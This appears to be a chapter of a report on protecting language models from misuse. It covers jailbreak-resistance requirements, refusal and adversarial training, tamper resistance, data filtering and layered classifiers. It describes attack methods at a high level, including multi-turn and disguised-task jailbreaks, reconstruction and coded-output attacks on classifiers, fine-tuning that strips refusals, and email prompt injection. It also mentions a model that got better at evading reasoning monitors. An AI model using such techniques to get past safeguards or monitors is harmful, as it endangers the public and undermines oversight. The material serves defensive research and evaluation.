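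*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, shows why the configuration matters. The assistants had two controls downstream of a provider's model. The provider's own blocking improved the separation of harmful from harmless requests by 55.3 points, while one downstream control reduced it by 4.3 points and the other had no effect. A company that looked only at the combined result might credit its own controls for the protection, then lose nearly all of it when it changed provider. The study recommends evaluating the access path that users get.

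No finite test can prove that a system never fails, so a tolerated failure level of zero can't be verified. If the level is a percentage, the requirement also needs to define what is counted. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one domain, so one that works on 70% doesn't count, though it would still be useful to an attacker. The critical blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't specify whether its one-in-twenty limit applied to jailbreaks.

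Requirements also need a numerical limit on the burden safeguards place on harmless requests, as in China's tests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* set a limit of 20% for harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The safeguards could tell the two apart to some extent, but they failed to meet the limit because the upper confidence bounds on the burden (roughly, the highest rates consistent with the results) were 51.8% and 40.9%. The safeguards would have appeared successful if the study had measured only how well they distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

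### Anthropic's requirement for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic published an early example of this work in May 2025. Its policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted this requirement.

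Anthropic decided to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them, because it had no solid statistics for setting a numerical target for the overall risk. After consulting outside experts, it assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger was therefore a "highly effective universal jailbreak", one that works for most questions in the domain and leaves the model's answers detailed and accurate.

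If that assumption is wrong, and a beginner could get a complete plan in one afternoon and carry it out without further help, a jailbreak that lasted a day would be enough. Anthropic considered this less likely but said it had no confident view, and it acknowledged that its protection against such short attacks was weaker.

The safeguards plan included classifiers that checked inputs and outputs in real time, and slower, more powerful ones that looked for jailbreaks afterwards. Staff manually vetted customers who needed an exemption from the real-time classifiers. Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but allowed weeks or months for deeper problems. In the AI Security Institute's terms, the real-time classifiers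 are system safeguards, the vetting is an access safeguard, and most of the rest is maintenance.

The nearest thing to a tolerated failure level is Anthropic's forecast. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker who needed weeks of help would keep losing access if those days came in short periods, but might have time to finish if they were consecutive. A limit on the longest unbroken period would therefore fit Anthropic's own account of the attacker better than a limit on total days. It would also be easier to enforce, because Anthropic said only that it would probably notice if jailbreaks became far more common than expected and would "consider costly remediations as needed".

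The plan for reassessment was more definite. Anthropic promised a review at least once a year and before it released a new model, put a model into a new product or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. It listed changes to watch for, including stolen customer credentials and signs that a universal jailbreak was worth more than the company paid for one. If a change seriously weakened its argument, a named officer had 30 days to investigate and take corrective action.

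An appendix lists each criterion from the policy beside the relevant evidence. Other developers could usefully copy this format because it makes gaps easy to see. The public version gives no details of the full threat model or the arrangements for third-party platforms. For red-teaming, the appendix relies partly on attacks against earlier classifiers, which were configured differently from those in Anthropic's products. Anthropic warns that the product classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust.

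The policy behind this report was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Anthropic could test this by running the old and new classifiers against the same attacks. But attackers have learned since 2025, so the old classifiers probably stop fewer attacks now than they did then, which makes matching them a lower standard than it sounds.

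The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its safeguards are hard to bypass reliably. For models that could help create novel weapons, the argument should hold even against well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own. It now explains its reasoning in reports every three to six months, including its *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

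One of Anthropic's recent goals is easier to test because it has a deadline and a standard for comparison. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's reward programme. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of programmes it ran between April and September, but it assessed the result itself. The goal concerns how well Anthropic searches for weaknesses, so reaching it is little evidence of how many remain.

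### Shared tests and tighter requirements

If every developer writes its own requirements, outsiders will struggle to compare the results. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for dealing with this problem.

It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates. They should also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. Developers should judge whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model.

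GovAI also recommends that requirements tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier. Tiers can be broad, so a model that has just entered one may be held to the same safeguards as a much more dangerous model that has almost reached the next. Developers should say in advance how requirements will change within a tier and how they will reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. GovAI's remaining recommendations are to give vetted scientists trusted access and to add oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's restrictions. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological requests, similarly grades requests by risk and recommends different access for different users.

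A benchmark that suits every product can't reflect the details of any one of them, so a developer can use a shared benchmark as an entry test and its own product specification for the main test. Timm and colleagues designed the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards roughly as an entry test of this kind. They regard failure as proof that a model lacks state-of-the-art protection, but say that passing doesn't show it is secure. The first version uses only static attacks, so a developer who expects attackers to learn from refusals needs further tests. GovAI also points out that most current evaluations focus on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after launch.

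### Two invented specifications

Both products and all the numbers in the table are invented. The first row contains a bad requirement for each product, and the other rows together make up a good one.

| | Invented example: public chatbot whose model could help with biological weapons | Invented example: office assistant that reads and sends email |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requirement | "The chatbot must resist jailbreaks." | "The assistant must resist jailbreaks." |
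| Harm | Accurate, detailed help with obtaining, making or spreading a biological agent that could kill many people. An answer counts as harmful if it contains at least half the relevant details that the model gives without safeguards. | The assistant sends, forwards or deletes email because of instructions in a message or attachment, and the user did not ask for this. |
| Attacker | Up to three people with science degrees but no training in biology. They have $2,000 and eight weeks, know the published jailbreaks, can open new accounts after a ban, and revise their attempts after each refusal. | An outsider with ordinary programming skills, $5,000 and two weeks. The attacker can buy the product to practise on and can send the victim 20 emails, but cannot log in as the victim. |
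| Configuration | Free and paid consumer accounts on the web and in the app, with web search on and the release versions of the model and classifiers. Business customers and vetted laboratories have separate requirements. | The default business account, which can read the whole mailbox, open attachments and send email to any address. |
| Tolerated failure | Skilled testers spend 1,000 hours attacking the system and find no universal jailbreak, meaning one that obtains harmful answers to at least 30 of 40 confidential questions. After launch, no published universal jailbreak works for more than three days in a row or 15 days a year. | Testers prepare 500 attacks and revise each one on a practice copy before the final attempt. At most five cause an unwanted action, and none sends a password or confidential file outside the company. |
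| Tolerated burden | The safeguards block at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations and at most 5% of harmless questions about biology and medicine. | With safeguards on, the assistant completes at least 95% of the ordinary tasks that it completes with them off. It asks for confirmation in at most one task in ten. |
| After a failure or change | The developer does not launch this configuration until it passes. It retests every three months and after any change to the model or classifiers. If the model begins to help trained biologists, the attacker becomes a team of ten with $1 million and a year. | The developer does not launch the assistant with permission to send email until it passes. It retests after any change to the model, tools or permissions. |

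A tester who found one jailbreak after a month could say the chatbot failed the bad requirement, the developer could cite thousands of blocked attempts to say it passed, and both would be right. The bad requirement for the assistant covers the wrong attack, because the assistant could resist every jailbreak and still forward the company's contracts to a stranger.

The chatbot's testers are more skilled than the attackers the developer expects, because a beginner can use an expert's methods once they are published. The three-day limit is based on an assumption, like Anthropic's, that attackers need weeks of help. If uplift tests suggested that one day of help was enough, the developer would have to tighten the limit.

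The chatbot has two limits on the burden because a low overall average can hide a high rate of blocking among biology students. If 1% of ordinary conversations are about biology, the safeguards could block a tenth of those and no other ordinary conversations, and still meet the overall limit of 0.1%. The separate limit of 5% for biology conversations rules this out.

A limit of five successful attacks in 500 allows the assistant a failure rate of 1%. If attackers sent one equally good attack to each of 10,000 employees, about 100 would succeed. A company that considers 100 too many can set a lower limit, which takes a larger test to check, or stop the assistant from sending email without the user's approval. Finding no leaked passwords in 500 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

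## Training the model to resist attack

Both invented products would start from a trained model, and the developer can train some resistance into that model before adding any other safeguard. This training adds little to the cost of each request, because the model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other answer. However, the developer can't inspect the weights to see exactly what the model has learned.

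### Refusal training

Refusal training requires a set of requests that the model should decline and a set that it should answer. People or other models write a good response to each request, and the developer trains the model to produce similar responses. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

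The developer decides which requests the model should refuse and how many similar-looking but harmless requests to include in the training data. If the developer includes too few, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a virus or a weapon.

Refusal training works well on openly malicious requests, but the model can learn to react to the wording of a request instead of the danger in the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. An attacker could therefore get the details by making the request sound harmless, and a firework technician could be refused because of poor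 wording.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training examples. Testers or automated programs attack the current model and save the attacks that succeed. The developer pairs each one with the response the model should have given, retrains the model, and repeats the process. Each round needs new attacks because the model has already been trained on the old ones.

The developer chooses the types of attack, the number of rounds and the share of harmless examples. Some harmless examples should use the same style as the attacks, or the model may learn to refuse any request written in that style. The developer should also keep some types of attack out of training and use them for testing. If the model resists only the types it was trained on, another round of the same examples won't help much.

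Researchers have tried to make training depend less on particular wordings by targeting the model's internal activity. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs this activity to encourage harmful answers, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that harmful text produces while preserving it for harmless text. It needs a collection of both.

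In *SoK*, a systematic review, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breaking against 13 jailbreak methods. Circuit breaking reduced attack success by an average of 71% on Mistral-7B and 77% on Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models. The reduction varied widely between attacks. On Mistral, it was 97% for one attack and only 23% for another. Circuit breaking also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks such as maths and logic.

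### Reasoning over a written policy

A model that reasons before answering can also consider whether it should answer. Yuan and colleagues describe deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to do this.

The developer writes a policy for each category of harm and collects requests in that category. A reasoning model receives each request with the policy and instructions to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the policy from the remaining requests and trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The new model learns to recall and apply the policy without having it in the request. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this behaviour.

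This method needs fewer handwritten answers than ordinary refusal training, but the policy must be clear enough for a model to apply. The extra reasoning takes time and computation on each request. Because training puts the rules in the weights, the developer must retrain the model for changes to the policy document to take effect.

Xu and colleagues found that their 13 attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on average against o1-mini, compared with about 62% against Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. They suggest that policy reasoning is one cause of the difference, and it may well be. But the average success rate was also low against Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 23.6%, and the review doesn't list policy reasoning among that model's training methods. Both o1-mini and Gemini also had other guardrails, so the comparison can't show how much of the protection came from reasoning.

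These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones are harder to attack. The random search by Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. But that result also doesn't show how much of the resistance came from training rather than other safeguards.

### Safe completion

Many requests can be partly answered without causing harm. Someone who asks how car thieves work could get a general description of common methods without instructions for stealing a particular car. Safe completion trains the model to give the harmless part and leave out the rest.

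OpenAI introduced this method with GPT-5. The training examples show three kinds of response, which are a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two:

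*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose the reward for an answer to a dangerous question is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A fully detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it over the other two. But an answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. The developer therefore has to set the penalties for small violations carefully, or the model will learn to commit them.

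Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They also found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

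Safety declined slightly on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. In a separate comparison on 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this difference can't all be attributed to safe completion.

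OpenAI ran these tests itself on requests from normal use of ChatGPT, so they don't show how well the method resists a determined attacker. An attacker could also try to assemble a dangerous answer from many limited ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### The instruction hierarchy

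An email assistant can receive instructions from several sources. The instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt first, the user second, and retrieved content such as web pages and emails last. The developer trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

The training data include conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. In one, the system prompt might restrict the model to questions about cooking, and the user might ask for tax advice. In another, the user might ask for a summary of an email that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, and the correct response is to summarise the email without forwarding anything. The data also need cases without conflict, such as a user asking the assistant to follow the steps in an attached manual. A model trained only on conflicts might ignore the manual.

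The developer decides what each level may change. For example, a system prompt might let users choose the language of an answer but not turn off a confirmation step. If the rules are too strict, users can't adjust things that should be up to them, and the product becomes annoying.

Xu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a system prompt's effect depends on the model. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced attack success by an average of 91% on Llama-3-8B but only 31% on Mistral-7B. They think Mistral's weaker safety training explains the difference. However, the attacks were jailbreaks by users, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to instructions hidden in email.

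Even a well-trained hierarchy is only a learned tendency, and an attacker may find wording that overcomes it. The developer therefore also needs to limit what the assistant can do with the mailbox.

### Why trained defences fail under pressure

Training covers a tiny sample of possible attacks, and the model has to generalise from it. Xu and colleagues point out that most safety training data contain short exchanges with a single request. Attackers can instead approach a forbidden subject over several turns, so that no single message looks much like the training examples. One such attack succeeded 61% of the time on average across ten models, and 53% against o1-mini, on which several other attacks almost never worked.

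Training for helpfulness causes a different problem. Developers want a model to follow unusual instructions, work with unfamiliar text and give people the benefit of the doubt, and attackers exploit this by disguising a harmful request as part of a legitimate task. An attack of this kind had the highest average success rate in the review, at 67%, and worked against o1-mini 68.5% of the time. If a developer made the model suspicious of every unusual task, people with legitimate ones, such as programmers and novelists, would soon stop using it.

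Adding more examples reduces these problems, but the developer should still end each round of training with tests on new attacks and on harmless requests that resemble them.

### How training compares with other defences

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on the same two small models. The percentages below are each defence's average reduction in attack success, calculated from the review's results as a simple average across the 13 attacks. With a 90% reduction, an attack that worked 80% of the time would still work 8% of the time.

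| Defence | How it works | Reduction on Mistral-7B | Reduction on Llama-3-8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Changes the model through training | 71% | 77% | 0.2 seconds |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety reminders to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 seconds |
| Hidden State Guard | Reads internal activity to detect harmful requests | 88% | 92% | 3.2 seconds |
| Llama Guard | Uses a separate model to check requests | 69% | 58% | 0.8 seconds |
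| Aligner | Uses a separate model to rewrite answers | 45% | 39% | 29.7 seconds |

Hidden State Guard had the best averages, but it reduced the success of the multi-turn attack by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. Xu and colleagues say that defences of this kind still need testing against attackers who know about them and adapt. Aligner was slow and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

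The review recommends trying combinations of defences, such as stronger safety training followed by a classifier, but doesn't measure how well they work. Combining defences seems the right direction for a hosted product. A developer shouldn't expect these percentages to carry over to a much larger model, and the best defence for Llama may be a poor choice for Mistral.

### When anyone can download the weights

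An open-weight model keeps only the defences trained into it, and a little further training is often enough to remove its refusals.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. In one common version, the developer simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the model so that the attack has less effect. This requires harmful examples for the simulation and harmless ones to preserve the model's abilities. The developer also chooses how strong an attack to simulate.

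The evidence for this method is discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five versions with added defences. They tried many settings for each attack and counted only those that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Most had no more than 8 billion parameters, but smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

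One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on the test of general abilities fell from about 45% to 18%. Most of that fall came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues got better results when they tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, including a drop from 0.56 to 0.07 for one model, but neither defence stopped the full-strength attack.

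The damage can also be accidental. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its own documents could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, so it should repeat its safety tests on the retrained model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches the model not to share what it knows but leaves the knowledge in place. Filtering the original training data is meant to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering for biology on models with 6.9 billion parameters.

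They first used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer and were kept without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checked the rest, and those it classified as harmless were also kept. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

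The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the sensitive topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on those topics, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the further training used ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

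Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, which a well-funded group could probably afford. The cost of collecting truly dangerous material, and how much a model would learn from it, are less certain.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together. An attacker who can find the right passage may need the model less, although the model could still explain a difficult paper to a beginner.

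Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can become rude or overly obedient without having seen examples of that behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to jailbreaks. They also tried adding deliberately false documents about biology, which worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores on the sensitive topics.

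Their experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so larger models could behave differently. Hossain and colleagues later tested only refusal-based defences, so their results are not evidence for or against filtering.

### Should open release require these defences?

The best argument for requiring developers to filter training data is that nobody can recall downloaded weights. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a classifier or switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make it safe before release. Filtering also takes little compute compared with training, and removing a narrow body of dangerous knowledge may sacrifice little that most users want.

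Opponents can point out that tamper-resistant training doesn't currently work, so requiring it would make developers spend money and weaken their models, and the public might wrongly believe that the models were safe. Filtering works better, but it can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a developer with a finished model would have to train a new one to use it. Smaller developers who adapt somebody else's model would have no practical way to comply. Open-weight models also let outside researchers study AI and keep a few companies from controlling it, and rules that discourage their release would reduce these benefits.

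A sensible requirement would depend on what the model can do. For most models, neither method is worth making compulsory. For a model that could give substantial help with biological weapons, filtering should be the minimum, and the developer should assume that attackers will remove the refusals. Before release, the developer should train a copy to comply with harmful requests, give that copy access to search and relevant documents, and measure the uplift. If the uplift is unacceptable, the developer should keep the weights private, because attackers could remove any other safeguard.

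## Setting classifiers on inputs, outputs and internal activity

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can run safety classifiers alongside it. It can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, and can adjust the classifier's threshold, the score at which the system acts, without any retraining. A small classifier can often protect a much larger model.

### Building a classifier from written rules

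Classifiers learn from labelled examples, but real examples of the worst requests are scarce. Few people ask for help with chemical weapons, and examples of future jailbreaks don't exist yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated examples instead.

The classifiers are based on a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless categories include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. As in refusal training, the harmless examples keep the classifier from treating the whole subject as dangerous.

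A model without safety training then wrote requests for every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker added more, including long attacks and attacks spread over several turns. The researchers also mixed in a large pool of ordinary requests collected from contractors rather than customers. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

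The first system had separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier read only the answer and updated its score after every token so it could stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it.

Stopping an answer partway is difficult because each training label applies to a whole answer, but the classifier has to act after seeing only the beginning. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict, from each partial answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. As training went on, they gradually replaced the current prediction with the highest prediction so far. This matches how the classifier is used, where one high score ends the answer and a lower score later can't restart it.

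### Testing the first generation

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours, by a cautious estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

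The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and new thresholds. It blocked more than 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

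The abstract gives these figures alongside the 3,000 hours, but the testers never attacked the later version. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it applies to rules on chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

When a sample of the testers' prompts was tried on different combinations of safeguards, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Even so, the classifiers reduced the success rate much more than the safety training did.

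### Long and disguised inputs

The alternative that needs the least computing power is a filter that looks for forbidden words and patterns. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) compared such a filter with four other add-on defences, using 74 elaborate prompts on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The filter was the weakest of the five. With it in place, about 42% of the prompts still worked on one version of Llama 3.2.

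The study's best defence was a second model that reviewed each answer. With it, no attacks worked on two of the six models, and about 9.5% worked on another. The study counted empty responses as safe, which may have made the defence look more effective than it was, so the ranking of defences is more useful than the exact rates.

Word filters miss rewordings, and long requests are even harder to filter. The harmful part may be one sentence in many pages, or each paragraph may be harmless until the model combines them. A filter that scores paragraphs separately will miss the combination, and one that averages its score over the whole text may give a low score despite the harmful sentence.

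Classifiers built from language models handle rewording better, but disguised requests and answers can still get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's first system. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in coded language that appears harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the request.

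Attackers get less accurate answers when they disguise a request, because the model also has to work through the disguise. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Since one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it even less.

### Reading the whole exchange

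Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring as the answer appears, using both the request and the answer so far. Coded language is easier to recognise when the classifier's input includes the instructions that set up the code.

Testers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight target questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the improvement could be partly luck. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

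To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller first classifier that read everything and passed about one exchange in ten to the better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little more computing time and doesn't block anybody. This arrangement, together with newer models and more efficient software, reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 and left the rate of vulnerabilities about the same. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for this system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

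The next version read the main model's internal activity with a linear probe. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one example from the paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

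Cunningham and colleagues changed their training method to correct two kinds of error that a simple probe makes. One unusual word can trigger the probe, so they averaged its scores over 16 tokens. The probe can also give a high score too early, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. They therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score and raise the score later if harmful content follows.

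On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a small separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe's score a 55% weight and the classifier's 45%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. Anthropic also ran the system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of customers' requests.

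| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Customer requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

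Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in compute relative to their own exchange classifier, but the saving is about 29-fold relative to the first generation. They also compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the first generation flagged only 0.073%. The final system flags slightly more requests than the two-stage version before it. Its big advantage is that it needs little compute, which matters because a developer is more likely to leave a safeguard switched on for everyone if it is cheap to run.

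### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI also checks content in stages. In the 2025 version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a fast classifier first decided whether an exchange was about biology, and a second classifier that used more compute examined those that were. Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting harm, and an attacker who wants detailed biology will find it hard to avoid the subject. The drawback is that the second classifier must also run on harmless biology exchanges, such as students' homework.

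In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider set of layers that includes model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The requirements are strictest for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists malicious users as one of two routes to severe cyber harm that the company must cover, both during development and before deployment.

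The latest models to go through this process are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI said it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than an older one, and separate classifiers provide some protection when that happens.

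Monitors can also become less effective when the model changes. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these monitors. A developer that uses such monitors should repeat the tests for each new model and monitor the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

### Choosing the threshold

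Once a classifier exists, the main decision is what score should trigger action. The right score depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests blocks 95 a day. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, or more than 500 for every harmful one it blocks. Lowering the rate to 0.05% reduces this to about 5,000, or 53 for every harmful one. Even then, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, so one blocked request is poor evidence for banning a customer.

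Cutting the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 0.05% while still catching 95% of attacks requires a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the old one would also make it catch fewer attacks. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the service would block 45,000 fewer harmless requests each day but let through 15 more harmful ones. Most people would accept that trade in a spam filter, but they might not if the harmful requests were for help with a biological weapon.

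The developer can make this comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from letting a harmful request through and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary block, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. This is the argument for a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks on purpose.

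A classifier's score isn't a reliable probability, because the training examples contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. A developer therefore can't simply set the threshold to 0.001, and has to run the classifier on real or realistic requests to see what each threshold would block.

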